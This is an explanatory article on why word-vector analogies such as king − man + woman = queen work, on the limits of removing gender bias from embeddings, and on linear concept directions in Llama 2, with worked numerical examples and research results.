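"Crown" is probably about as common near "king" as near "queen", and about equally rare near "man" and "woman", so the king-to-queen and man-to-woman ratios should both be close to 1. "His" is more common near "king" than near "queen", and more common near "man" than near "woman", and the condition requires these two ratios to be equal.

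To get from ratios to offsets, take word2vec's ideal dot products and let x also stand for the neighbour vector of the word x. Subtracting the value for "queen" from the value for "king" cancels both log k and p(x):

(king − queen)·x = PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = log [ p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ]

The same holds for man − woman. If the ratios are equal, then

(king − queen − man + woman)·x = 0

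for every x. As long as the neighbour vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. So king − man + woman = queen, exactly.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for word2vec vectors that fit the PMI table perfectly. They also proved the converse, that exact arithmetic requires equal ratios. Researchers had previously only conjectured the link, with GloVe in mind. The proof does not explain why real text should have roughly equal ratios, or why the arithmetic still works in vectors that fit the table poorly.

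### Random walks, distances and paraphrases

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) gave the earliest rigorous answer. It treats a text as the product of a random walk, in which a topic vector of length 1 represents what the text is about at each moment and drifts slowly in random directions. As *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) restates the model, the probability of a word w given topic vector c is proportional to exp(c·w), so words whose vectors point towards the current topic are likely. Because the topic changes slowly, words with similar vectors tend to appear close together, and their dot products reflect their PMI even when the vectors have few dimensions.

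Arora and colleagues assume, without explaining why, that the ratios match up to some noise, and show that low-dimensional vectors reduce the noise. Each word in the vocabulary gives one equation for the offset king − queen, as in the derivation above. With 10,000 words and 300-dimensional vectors, that is 10,000 noisy equations for 300 unknowns, so unrelated errors largely cancel. This requires the word vectors to be spread evenly in all directions. The model also requires the sum of exp(c·w) over all words to be nearly the same for every topic c, and in the paper's measurements it mostly stayed within 10% of its average. The even spread is more doubtful. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments by David Mimno and Laure Thompson in which word2vec vectors generally did not have it.

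Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for a condition that involves only the words in the analogy. Equal offsets place the four words at the corners of a parallelogram, so opposite sides must have the same length. In their idealised setting, the distance between two word vectors depends only on a quantity they call co-occurrence-shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

The higher this value, the shorter the distance. The arithmetic can therefore be exact only if king–queen has the same csPMI as man–woman, king–man has the same csPMI as queen–woman, and the four vectors lie in one plane. This result assumes that the vectors fit the PMI table perfectly, that every word is equally likely to occur near itself, and that the neighbour vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors.

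Ethayarajh and colleagues state that these conditions are also sufficient, but their geometric argument has a gap. In a symmetrical trapezium, the two legs are equal in length, as are the two diagonals. If the legs are taken as the offsets and the diagonals as the other two sides, all the conditions hold, but the offsets are not parallel. The proof of the ratio condition does not depend on this step.

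They tested the idea on the 14 relations of the Google test. The more csPMI varied between the pairs of a relation, the lower the accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70. It varied least for capitals of common countries, the easiest relation, and most for currencies, the hardest. The pattern has exceptions, however. For example, csPMI varied less for past-tense pairs than for family pairs, but accuracy was lower for the past-tense pairs. Frequency could also account for part of the correlation, because rare pairs give both noisy statistics and poorly fitted vectors. A country and its currency typically occurred together only 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with more than 3,400 times for a common country and its capital.

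Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object to assuming that a word's two vectors are equal. Equal vectors would require a PMI table with no negative eigenvalues (explained below), and real tables have them. The same objection applies if one vector is a scaled copy of the other. Their own account allows the vectors to differ and starts from paraphrase, which they define by the words that appear nearby. "King" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words around "king" have the same distribution as the words around "man" and "royal" when those two occur together. Sets can also paraphrase each other, and the royal analogy requires {man, queen} to paraphrase {woman, king}.

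Allen and Hospedales derive an identity that holds for any four words, related or not:

PMI(queen, x) = PMI(king, x) − PMI(man, x) + PMI(woman, x) + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error is

log [ p(x | man, queen) / p(x | woman, king) ]

where both probabilities concern stretches of text that contain both words of the set. The dependence error arises because the words within each set do not occur independently of each other. It consists of matching terms for the two sets, which can cancel. The constant log k cancels too, so the result carries over to word2vec if its vectors are roughly a linear compression of the PMI table. Since the identity is always true, it explains analogies only if the errors are small for analogies and large for other words.

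Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured the errors in a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. The assumption of linear compression held up moderately well. Vectors computed by a linear formula from each word's PMI values had an average correlation of 0.64 with the word2vec vectors. But only 16% of the two-word sets that the BATS analogies require ever occurred together within a window of five words, so the other paraphrases could not exist and their errors were undefined. Word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window still did as well on BATS as Fournier and Dunbar expected.

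Where both sets did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how closely they paraphrased one side of the analogy. The correct pair's average rank was between 0.7 million and 52 million, depending on the relation. Some of the mismatch may be sampling noise, because three-word combinations are rare in a corpus of that size, and the true probabilities could match better than the counts do. Still, word2vec learns only from pairs of words, and it learned the regularities from text in which most of the supposed paraphrases were absent.

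### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues explain why the ratios should match. They borrow from psychology the idea that a word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not, male or female, singular or plural. They assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. In the simplest version, every attribute has two equally common values and a strength s between 0 and 1. Two words that have the same value of an attribute occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that differ occur together 1 − s times as often. The factors for all attributes multiply.

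The smallest world with an analogy has four words and two attributes. Let royalty have a strength of 0.8 and gender a strength of 0.5. "King" and "queen" share royalty and differ in gender, so they occur together 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| woman | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
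| king | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| queen | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Dividing the row for "man" by the row for "woman" gives 3, 1/3, 3, 1/3. Dividing "king" by "queen" gives the same four numbers, so the ratio condition holds exactly.

Taking logarithms turns the table into PMI values and the products into sums. Each word's row becomes a constant plus a part for royalty plus a part for gender. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves only the change in royalty, and adding that to "woman" gives "queen". For example, in the last column, log 0.9 − log 0.1 + log 0.3 = log 2.7, which is the entry for "queen". The raw numbers do not add up this way, since 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.3 is 1.1, not 2.7.

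One way to get short vectors from a symmetric table is to split the table into layers. Each layer has a pattern, which assigns one number to every word (an eigenvector), and a strength (an eigenvalue). The layer's entry for two words is the product of its strength and the two words' numbers. The best embedding with K numbers per word keeps the K strongest layers. Each number in a word's vector is the word's number in one of these layers times the square root of that layer's strength.

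The raw table has four layers. One is constant and gives every word the coordinate 1. The other three give these coordinates:

| | Royalty | Gender | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | −0.894 | −0.707 | +0.632 |
| woman | −0.894 | +0.707 | −0.632 |
| king | +0.894 | −0.707 | −0.632 |
| queen | +0.894 | +0.707 | +0.632 |
| king − man + woman | +0.894 | +0.707 | −1.897 |

The coordinates' sizes are the square roots of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The arithmetic fails on the last coordinate because its sign is the product of the other two signs, and adding and subtracting vectors does not preserve that relationship. The sum "king" − "man" + "woman" matches "queen" on royalty and gender, but its last coordinate is −1.897 instead of +0.632. It lies 2.53 away from "queen" and only 1.90 from "king", so the nearest word is "king".

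The table of logarithms has no product layer. Apart from the constant, each word's coordinates are ±1.048 for royalty and ±0.741 for gender, so the four words form a rectangle and king − man + woman equals queen exactly.

Shortening the vectors can also make the arithmetic work for the raw table. Keeping only the three strongest layers drops the product and makes the arithmetic exact. Keeping only two drops gender as well, so "king" and "queen" have the same vector. This is a small example of an effect Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain, that analogies from raw counts at first improve as the vectors get longer.

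The example also shows how large the product coordinate can be before the arithmetic fails. "Queen" is nearer to the sum than "king" is only if the square of the product coordinate is less than a third of the square of the gender coordinate. At that limit, the cosine between the offsets queen − king and woman − man is 0.5, the same threshold that applies to any analogy with equally long offsets when the program may return the input words. Here the square of the product coordinate is 0.4 and that of the gender coordinate is 0.5, so the cosine is only 0.11 and "king" is nearer than "queen". For raw counts, the square of the product coordinate is one strength times the other, so the arithmetic works with all four layers only if both strengths are below one third.

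### Larger vocabularies and deleted pairs

With more attributes, the raw table also has layers for products of two attributes, three attributes, and so on. The product layer of two strong attributes can displace the layer of a weak one. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 give a product layer with a relative strength of 0.72, which ranks above the layer of an attribute with strength 0.3. The table of logarithms never has more than one layer per attribute plus a constant, whatever the strengths. In simulations with 8 attributes and 256 words, vectors from the logarithms solved every analogy once they had as many dimensions as there were attributes. Vectors from the raw table did well only when the strengths were nearly equal and the vectors included a complete group of layers.

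Korchinski and colleagues compared these predictions with Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. As predicted, vectors from the logarithms solved more analogies than vectors from the raw table, and their accuracy levelled off as they gained dimensions. The eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table varied widely, as they do in the model when attribute strengths vary widely. They see this as evidence against the random-walk theory, because vectors spread evenly in all directions, as that theory assumes, would give equal eigenvalues. The comparison supports the general shape of their model but does not show that real words have independent two-valued attributes, since other models could also produce a wide spread.

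Real languages do not have a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy, but neither problem matters much in a large vocabulary. Every word carries some evidence about an attribute, so the strength of the attribute's layer grows in proportion to the number of words, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number. For 12 attributes and 4,096 words, the layer's strength scales as 4,096 and the noise as 64. Korchinski and colleagues simulated this case with moderate noise and only 15% of the words, which removes over 97% of the table. The arithmetic still worked very well, though with very long vectors it eventually got worse as layers made of noise added up.

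The same reasoning explains why analogies survive even when the training text never shows the words of a pair together, as Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos found in 2020. If every sentence containing both "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", or "actor" and "actress" is removed, the offsets still match. This would be hard to explain if the offset came from the two words occurring together. In the model, the evidence about gender comes from the other words they occur with. "King" occurs more often with "his", "duke" and "father", and "queen" with "her", "duchess" and "mother".

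With 12 attributes, 2,048 pairs of words differ only in gender. Deleting these pairs' entries changes 4,096 of the table's 16.8 million entries, which is too few to disturb the gender layer. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on Wikipedia by deleting the entries for the pairs in each relation of the Google test, and accuracy hardly changed.

### The order in which word2vec learns

These calculations say which vectors would fit a table best. They do not say which vectors training finds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified word2vec until they could solve its training exactly. They replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, used one vector per word instead of two, and changed how much each word pair counts. In this version, training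 fits a table with the entries

2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

where r is the number of times as often as chance that two words occur together. When r is close to 1, this is almost the same as PMI, or log r. But for words that never occur together it is −2, whereas PMI is minus infinity.

The vectors that best fit the PMI table by ordinary least squares scored only 8.4% on the Google test, compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 66.3% for the best fit to the new bounded table. Least squares gives too much weight to the huge negative values of words that rarely appear together. Korchinski and colleagues got good results from logarithms on Wikipedia because they first added 0.01 to the ratios, which limits how negative the values can become. So PMI describes what word2vec would learn with unlimited dimensions and training, while the bounded table better describes what it does learn.

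In the four-word world, the bounded table has a product coordinate of 0.34, between 0.63 for raw counts and 0 for logarithms. "Queen" is now narrowly the nearest word to king − man + woman, at a distance of 1.36 compared with 1.43 for "king".

The simplified model starts from very small random vectors and learns the layers one at a time, strongest first. A layer with twice the strength takes roughly half as long to appear. On 2 billion words of Wikipedia, the words closest to the first direction were names such as Jones and Scott, which are typical of biographies. Those closest to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "located" and "adjacent". A war theme appeared around the tenth, and by the hundredth Karkada and colleagues could find no clear theme. Ordinary word2vec learned very similar directions in nearly the same order. Stopping the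 training early therefore has much the same effect as using shorter vectors.

This also weakens Allen and Hospedales' objection to using one vector per word. A single set of vectors cannot reproduce the layers with negative eigenvalues, which made up 5,205 of the 10,000 in Karkada and colleagues' table. But vectors of 200 numbers can represent only the strongest positive layers anyway.

An offset such as went − going draws mainly on a handful of these directions, many of which concern history or change over time, and none of which is simply gender or tense. Karkada and colleagues collected the offsets of all the pairs in a relation and found that each offset looks like a shared vector, nearly the same as the average offset, plus random noise. As training adds directions, it first captures more of the shared vector and later adds mostly noise. Analogy scores were higher for relations whose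 shared vector stood out more clearly from the noise.

This picture fits the measurements on BATS better than a theory of exact parallelograms does. It explains why offsets are only weakly parallel and why averaging over many pairs helps. It also explains why accuracy can stay high while the offsets get noisier. Extra dimensions move words further apart, so Tokyo can remain the nearest word to Paris − France + Japan even as its distance from that point grows.

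### Relations that should fail

The arithmetic should fail when attributes interact, meaning that the effect of one attribute on a word's neighbours depends on another. For example, "milk" is presumably far more common near "cow" than near "bull", but not far more common near "woman" than near "man". Sex and species interact here, so the ratios differ between the two pairs, and so do the offsets.

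An interaction between royalty and gender puts a product layer back into the table of logarithms. In the four-word world, the squares of the royalty and gender coordinates are 1.10 and 0.55. By the one-third rule, "queen" remains the nearest word if the square of the product coordinate is below 0.18, and "king" becomes the nearest if it is larger. An analogy test can therefore fail to detect a mild interaction, even though the interaction makes the two offsets unequal.

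Words with several senses cause a similar problem, because their counts mix the neighbours of all the senses. The rock band Queen adds "guitar" and "album" to the neighbours of "queen", with no counterpart for "woman". Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the analogy "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail because all four words have many meanings.

Number comes close to an independent attribute, because a plural noun occurs with words such as "many" and "are" almost regardless of what it refers to. Other relations do not correspond to any one attribute. No comparable set of words distinguishes both "kennel" from "dog" and "hive" from "bee", or both "couch" from "sofa" and "auto" from "car". This agrees with the results on BATS, where offsets are most consistent for inflections and least consistent for dictionary relations such as synonyms. The support is only indirect, because the types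 of relation also differ in other ways, including how often their words occur.

Some attributes apply only within a category, as being a capital applies only to cities. Korchinski and colleagues' model does not cover such hierarchies in general, but they worked out a version in which an attribute can also have a neutral value, for words to which it does not apply. In that version, the contrast between the other two values still has its own layer, with almost the same strength. The vocabulary can therefore contain many words to which gender does not apply, such as "table" and "Tuesday", and these need not disturb the step from "king" to "queen".

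## The gender direction in word vectors and the attempt to remove it

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a direction shared by offsets such as she − he and woman − man in Google's published word2vec vectors. They projected other words onto this direction to measure how strongly text associates those words with women or men, then subtracted the projections to remove the association. The projections measured the association reasonably well, but subtracting them left most of the information about it in the vectors.

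### Finding the direction

The procedure starts from ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. Ten pairs are better than one because a single offset, such as the one between "king" and "queen", also includes differences unrelated to gender.

To find what the pairs share, Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis. They subtracted from each word the midpoint of its pair, which turns "she" and "he" into plus and minus half of she − he. They then looked for the vector g of length 1 that maximises

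Σ (dᵢ · g)²

where dᵢ is the offset of pair i. (Subtracting the average offset from all ten offsets, which might seem the more natural way to centre them, would delete exactly the part that the pairs have in common.) Further components maximise the same sum at right angles to the earlier ones.

One component accounted for most of the total, which does not happen with ten random vectors. When the offsets all have length 1, a component's share of the total is its average squared cosine with them, so a share above one half puts g within about 45 degrees of a typical offset. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) reports a somewhat lower share for the first component, about 48%, and nearly 80% for the first five combined. Gender pairs have a clear common direction, but a substantial part of each offset lies outside it.

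### Scoring occupations

Because the word vectors have length 1, a word's projection w·g is also its cosine with g. Suppose g is (1, 0, 0), with positive values meaning female, and "babysit" is (0.36, 0.48, 0.80). Its projection is 0.36×1 + 0.48×0 + 0.80×0 = 0.36.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by projecting their word vectors onto she − he. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. Ten American crowd workers also judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female or male, and the projections had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with their judgements. GloVe vectors trained on web pages gave a similar ranking to word2vec vectors trained on news text (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern is not limited to one method or to news text.

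The projections are small, though. The average absolute cosine with g across 327 occupations was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call substantial. A random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, and a word with a cosine of 0.08 has only 0.6% of its squared length along g.

### Neutralise and equalise

Some words, such as "queen" and "brother", should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help pick 218 of these words, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full vocabulary. They treated the rest as neutral.

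The "neutralise" step subtracts a neutral word's projection and scales the result back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g) g) / |w − (w·g) g|

"Equalise" deals with pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, which differ in more than gender. It averages the parts of the two vectors that lie outside g, calls the average ν, and gives the two words the new vectors

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

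An invented example shows why both steps are necessary:

| | Original | Neutralised | Neutralised and equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | (0, 0.51, 0.86) | (0, 0.51, 0.86) |
| grandmother | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | (0.71, 0.70, 0) |
| grandfather | (−0.60, 0.80, 0) | (−0.60, 0.80, 0) | (−0.71, 0.70, 0) |
| cosine of babysit and grandmother | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
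| cosine of babysit and grandfather | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

In this example, neutralising alone overcorrects and leaves "babysit" closer to "grandfather", because the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in their second number. After equalising, every neutral word is equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the effect by having a program search for pairs of fairly similar words whose offset pointed the same way as she − he. Of the best 150 pairs, 19% were judged to be stereotypes by at least half of the crowd workers, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry. After the two steps, the figure fell to 6%. Scores on two tests of word similarity and one of analogies changed by less than half a point.

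The fall from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it looks. Once two words are neutral, the offset between them is at right angles to g, so the search can hardly find the pair, whatever other stereotypes the vectors contain. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also affect how neutral words relate to each other, and called this indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" and "waitress" were much closer to "softball" than to "football". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced them among the words closer to "softball". The paper could offer only examples, because there was no agreed measure of how much of such a similarity is due to gender.

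### The old bias is still in the vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most female-biased and the 500 most male-biased words according to the original projection, leaving out words like "mother", and used a standard algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without labels. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. For comparison, they ran both tests on a version of GloVe by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, which is trained to push gender into the last number of each vector so that users can drop it. Chance accuracy is 50% in every case.

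| | word2vec | word2vec, debiased | GloVe | GloVe, gender-neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the old bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers the old bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Each word's nearest neighbours had hardly changed either. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The correlation between a word's original projection onto the gender direction and the number of formerly male-biased words among its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.741 to 0.686.

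These tests use the most biased words, where recovery is easiest. The labels are only the sign of the deleted projection, and some of the words at the male end, such as "teammates" and "training camp", come from sport. The classifier may therefore be recognising topics that newspapers associate with men. Such associations could still do harm. Gonen and Goldberg worry mainly that a program that sorts job applications will learn to favour words typical of men's résumés, which it could do without using "he" or "she".

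### How information survives when every projection is zero

Suppose that the first number in each vector is the projection on g and the second reflects how often the word occurs in texts about care and office work:

| | Original | Projection removed |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.2, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| receptionist | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| captain | (−0.2, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |
| warrior | (−0.2, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

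All four projections are now zero, but the sign of the second number still separates the two groups. Principal component analysis misses this second direction because neither "she" and "he" nor "daughter" and "son" differ along it. The ten pairs are useful for finding g because they differ in little besides gender, but for the same reason g leaves out most of what text associates with women or men.

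The small size of the projections explains why the neighbours stay put. If two words have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and 0.08 with g, removing g changes their cosine to

(0.5 − 0.08²) / (1 − 0.08²) ≈ 0.497

Even with projections of 0.3, the cosine similarity would fall only to 0.45. Debiasing barely moved the words relative to each other, so it preserved both the useful similarities and the stereotyped ones. This is also why the benchmark scores stayed about the same.

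A direction can therefore measure a concept without containing all the information about it. The projection on g tracks human judgements because it correlates with a word's gender associations, but projections on other directions also correlate with them. Gonen and Goldberg describe this as the difference between measuring a word's gender association and determining it.

Removing more components of the same ten or so offsets does not solve the problem. When Kresin and colleagues tried this in GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors, removing the first component necessarily reduced the average projection of neutral words on the gender direction almost to zero. Scores on a test that compares the average cosines between groups of words, such as career words and men's names, changed slowly and erratically. Each further component removed also changed more of the words' nearest neighbours.

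### Erasing everything that linear training can find

Later methods use labelled examples instead of pronouns to find what to remove. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to distinguish male-biased from female-biased words, removed the direction it used from the vectors, and repeated the process on the result. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on this task had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

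Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that removing one direction, if it is the right one, is enough to prevent linear prediction of two classes. They proved that linear prediction is useless exactly when the two classes have the same average vector. Equal averages make it useless because, with a convex loss, such as the usual training losses, a linear predictor does at least as badly on a class as it would if every vector in the class were replaced by the class average. If the averages are equal, the predictor would then give every example the same output, so it cannot beat a constant guess.

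In the four-word example, the class averages are (0.2, 0.85) and (−0.2, −0.85). The difference between them is (0.4, 1.7), which points mostly along the second number and not along g. LEACE removes this difference while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P keeps only the direction that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

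The guarantee covers only linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, so other linear classifiers may still detect gender. Suppose that after erasure the women's vectors lie at −3 and 3 on a line and the men's at −1 and 1. Both averages are 0, so ordinary training produces a classifier that gives everyone the same score. But a hand-set rule that calls everything above 2 a woman is right in three cases out of four. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because counting errors is not a convex loss. A non-linear classifier can separate the two groups completely by squaring the numbers, which gives 9 for women and 1 for men.

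He, Li and colleagues (2026) identify two more limits in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. The averages are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser, and a concept that is linearly undetectable in the whole data set can remain detectable within a subgroup. They showed the second effect with image embeddings, but the mathematics is the same for text, so gender could be undetectable across all biographies and still be detectable among those of nurses.

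Linear erasure does have practical effects. Belrose and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict people's professions from BERT embeddings of their short biographies. Applying LEACE to the embeddings lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and it reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose again to 0.158.

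### Non-linear recovery

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) ran the clearest test of what linear erasure leaves behind. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, they applied LEACE and then trained neural networks to recover the erased attribute.

| Embeddings | Attribute | Before | After LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | old gender bias | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| BERT biographies | person's gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
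| Tweets | dialect | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

The biographies are the most convincing case because their labels describe real people and do not come from a projection. A neural network predicts gender correctly from those vectors almost every time, even though a linear probe would recover no information about it.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method projects the embeddings onto fewer dimensions so that the whole distributions of the two groups match, not just their averages. Reducing the accuracy of gender prediction on the biographies to 55.9% required discarding 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and the accuracy of profession prediction fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. So gender information in these embeddings is spread over a large part of the space.

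Nonlinear methods do better. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier methods left attributes recoverable from BERT embeddings at 8 to 14 points above chance, and their own method reduced this to chance. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report the best result so far in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to compress each embedding into a code that is statistically independent of gender, and a second to rebuild the embedding from the code plus the person's gender, which works only if the code keeps everything else. On the BERT biographies, gender accuracy fell to about 56% while profession accuracy stayed at about 74%, compared with 61% for the best version of Akbari and colleagues' method.

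Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the code is perfectly independent of gender and the rebuilding is perfect. Their proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is already independent of gender, which is not true of real biographies. If most of the nurses in a data set are women, an embedding that reveals who is a nurse also reveals something about who is a woman.

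## Word pairs and concepts in Llama 2 and other language models

According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts are directions both in static word vectors and inside neural networks such as the language model Llama 2. The term was rare until 2022, but Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using it in 2025.

Researchers have tested several claims about linear structure, with different results. In Llama 2, the offsets between words that differ in gender share a direction, as do the offsets between singulars and plurals, but the offsets between parts and wholes do not. Many facts have to be represented with a matrix instead of an offset, and the days of the week with a circle.

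### Measuring a concept and changing it

A language model's log odds between two candidates for the next token are h·(a − b), where h is the last contextual embedding and a and b are the tokens' output vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) build on this formula in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for gender, and "king" and "roi" are one for the change from English to French. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

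Park and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a concept can be linear. In the subspace sense, the offsets of all the concept's word pairs point the same way, though their lengths may differ. In the measurement sense, projecting h onto a direction gives the log odds that the next word has the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to h changes the concept in the output without changing separable concepts.

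At the last layer, the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. If queen − king is a multiple of some direction g, then the log odds of "queen" over "king" are the same multiple of h·g. Intervention usually needs a different vector. For example, suppose the output vectors are king (−2, −1), queen (0, −1), roi (0, 1) and reine (2, 1). The gender offset is (2, 0) in both languages, and the offset from English to French is (2, 2) for both words. Adding the gender direction (1, 0) to h raises the log odds of both "queen" over "king" and "roi" over "king" by 2. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

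So (1, 0) measures gender and (1, −1) changes it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that measuring a concept and changing it involve different mathematical objects, although software stores both as lists of numbers. A change of coordinates affects the two differently, and evidence about one applies to the other only if we first choose a way to measure angles.

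### The causal inner product

Training does not make that choice. If one doubled the first number in every output vector and halved it in every h, all dot products and all predictions would stay the same, but the angles between the output vectors would change. Park and colleagues therefore look for a geometry in which separable concepts are perpendicular. Their causal inner product of two vectors a and b is

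⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here γ is the output vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is its covariance matrix, a measure of how the vector's entries vary together. The formula rests on the assumption that, for such a word, knowing the value of one concept does not help predict the value of a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products. Park and colleagues use the simplest one and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing it over the others.

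In the four-word example, the first numbers have a variance of 2, the second numbers have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The inverse of the covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying this inverse by the gender direction (1, 0) gives (1, −1), the vector that changes only gender. The causal inner product of (1, 0) and the French direction (1, 1) is 0, although the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees.

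Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the output vectors (rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions) and then taking ordinary dot products.

### Which concepts passed in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens and output vectors of 4,096 numbers. Most of the concepts come from BATS. The others include four translation pairs, such as English to French, and the step from a common word to a rarer synonym. A word has its own output vector only if it is a single token, so they could not use "princess", which Llama 2 splits into "prin" and "cess". That left 63 pairs for plurals, 46 for English and French, 15 for countries and capitals, and 11 for gender.

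For each pair, they projected its offset onto the average offset of the concept's other pairs and compared the result with the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. The counterfactual pairs were clearly better aligned than the random pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts, including gender, translation, plurals, and countries and capitals. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part, such as "bus" to "seats".

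This test is lenient because the definition requires all the offsets to be parallel, while the experiment shows only that they are more parallel than random ones. Comparing against random pairs also cannot rule out that capitals simply lie in a different region from countries. Fournier and colleagues' shuffled pairs would be a stricter comparison.

The measurement test is more convincing because it uses different data. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not.

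Park and colleagues tested interventions on prompts such as "Long live the", for which Llama 2's most likely next word is "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector made "Queen" the most likely next word, and a slightly larger multiple made it "queen". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman". The log odds of "queen" over "king" rose steadily, while those of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. But at the last layer these changes are dot products between the added vector and the offsets, so they measure the alignment of the offsets a second time. The experiment also shows that the intended word can become more likely than every other token in the 32,000-token vocabulary, not just its partner.

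### Random concepts are nearly perpendicular too

Most pairs of separable concepts were almost perpendicular under the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that it respects meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. The cosine of two random vectors with n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2. Whitening pushes vectors further towards right angles.

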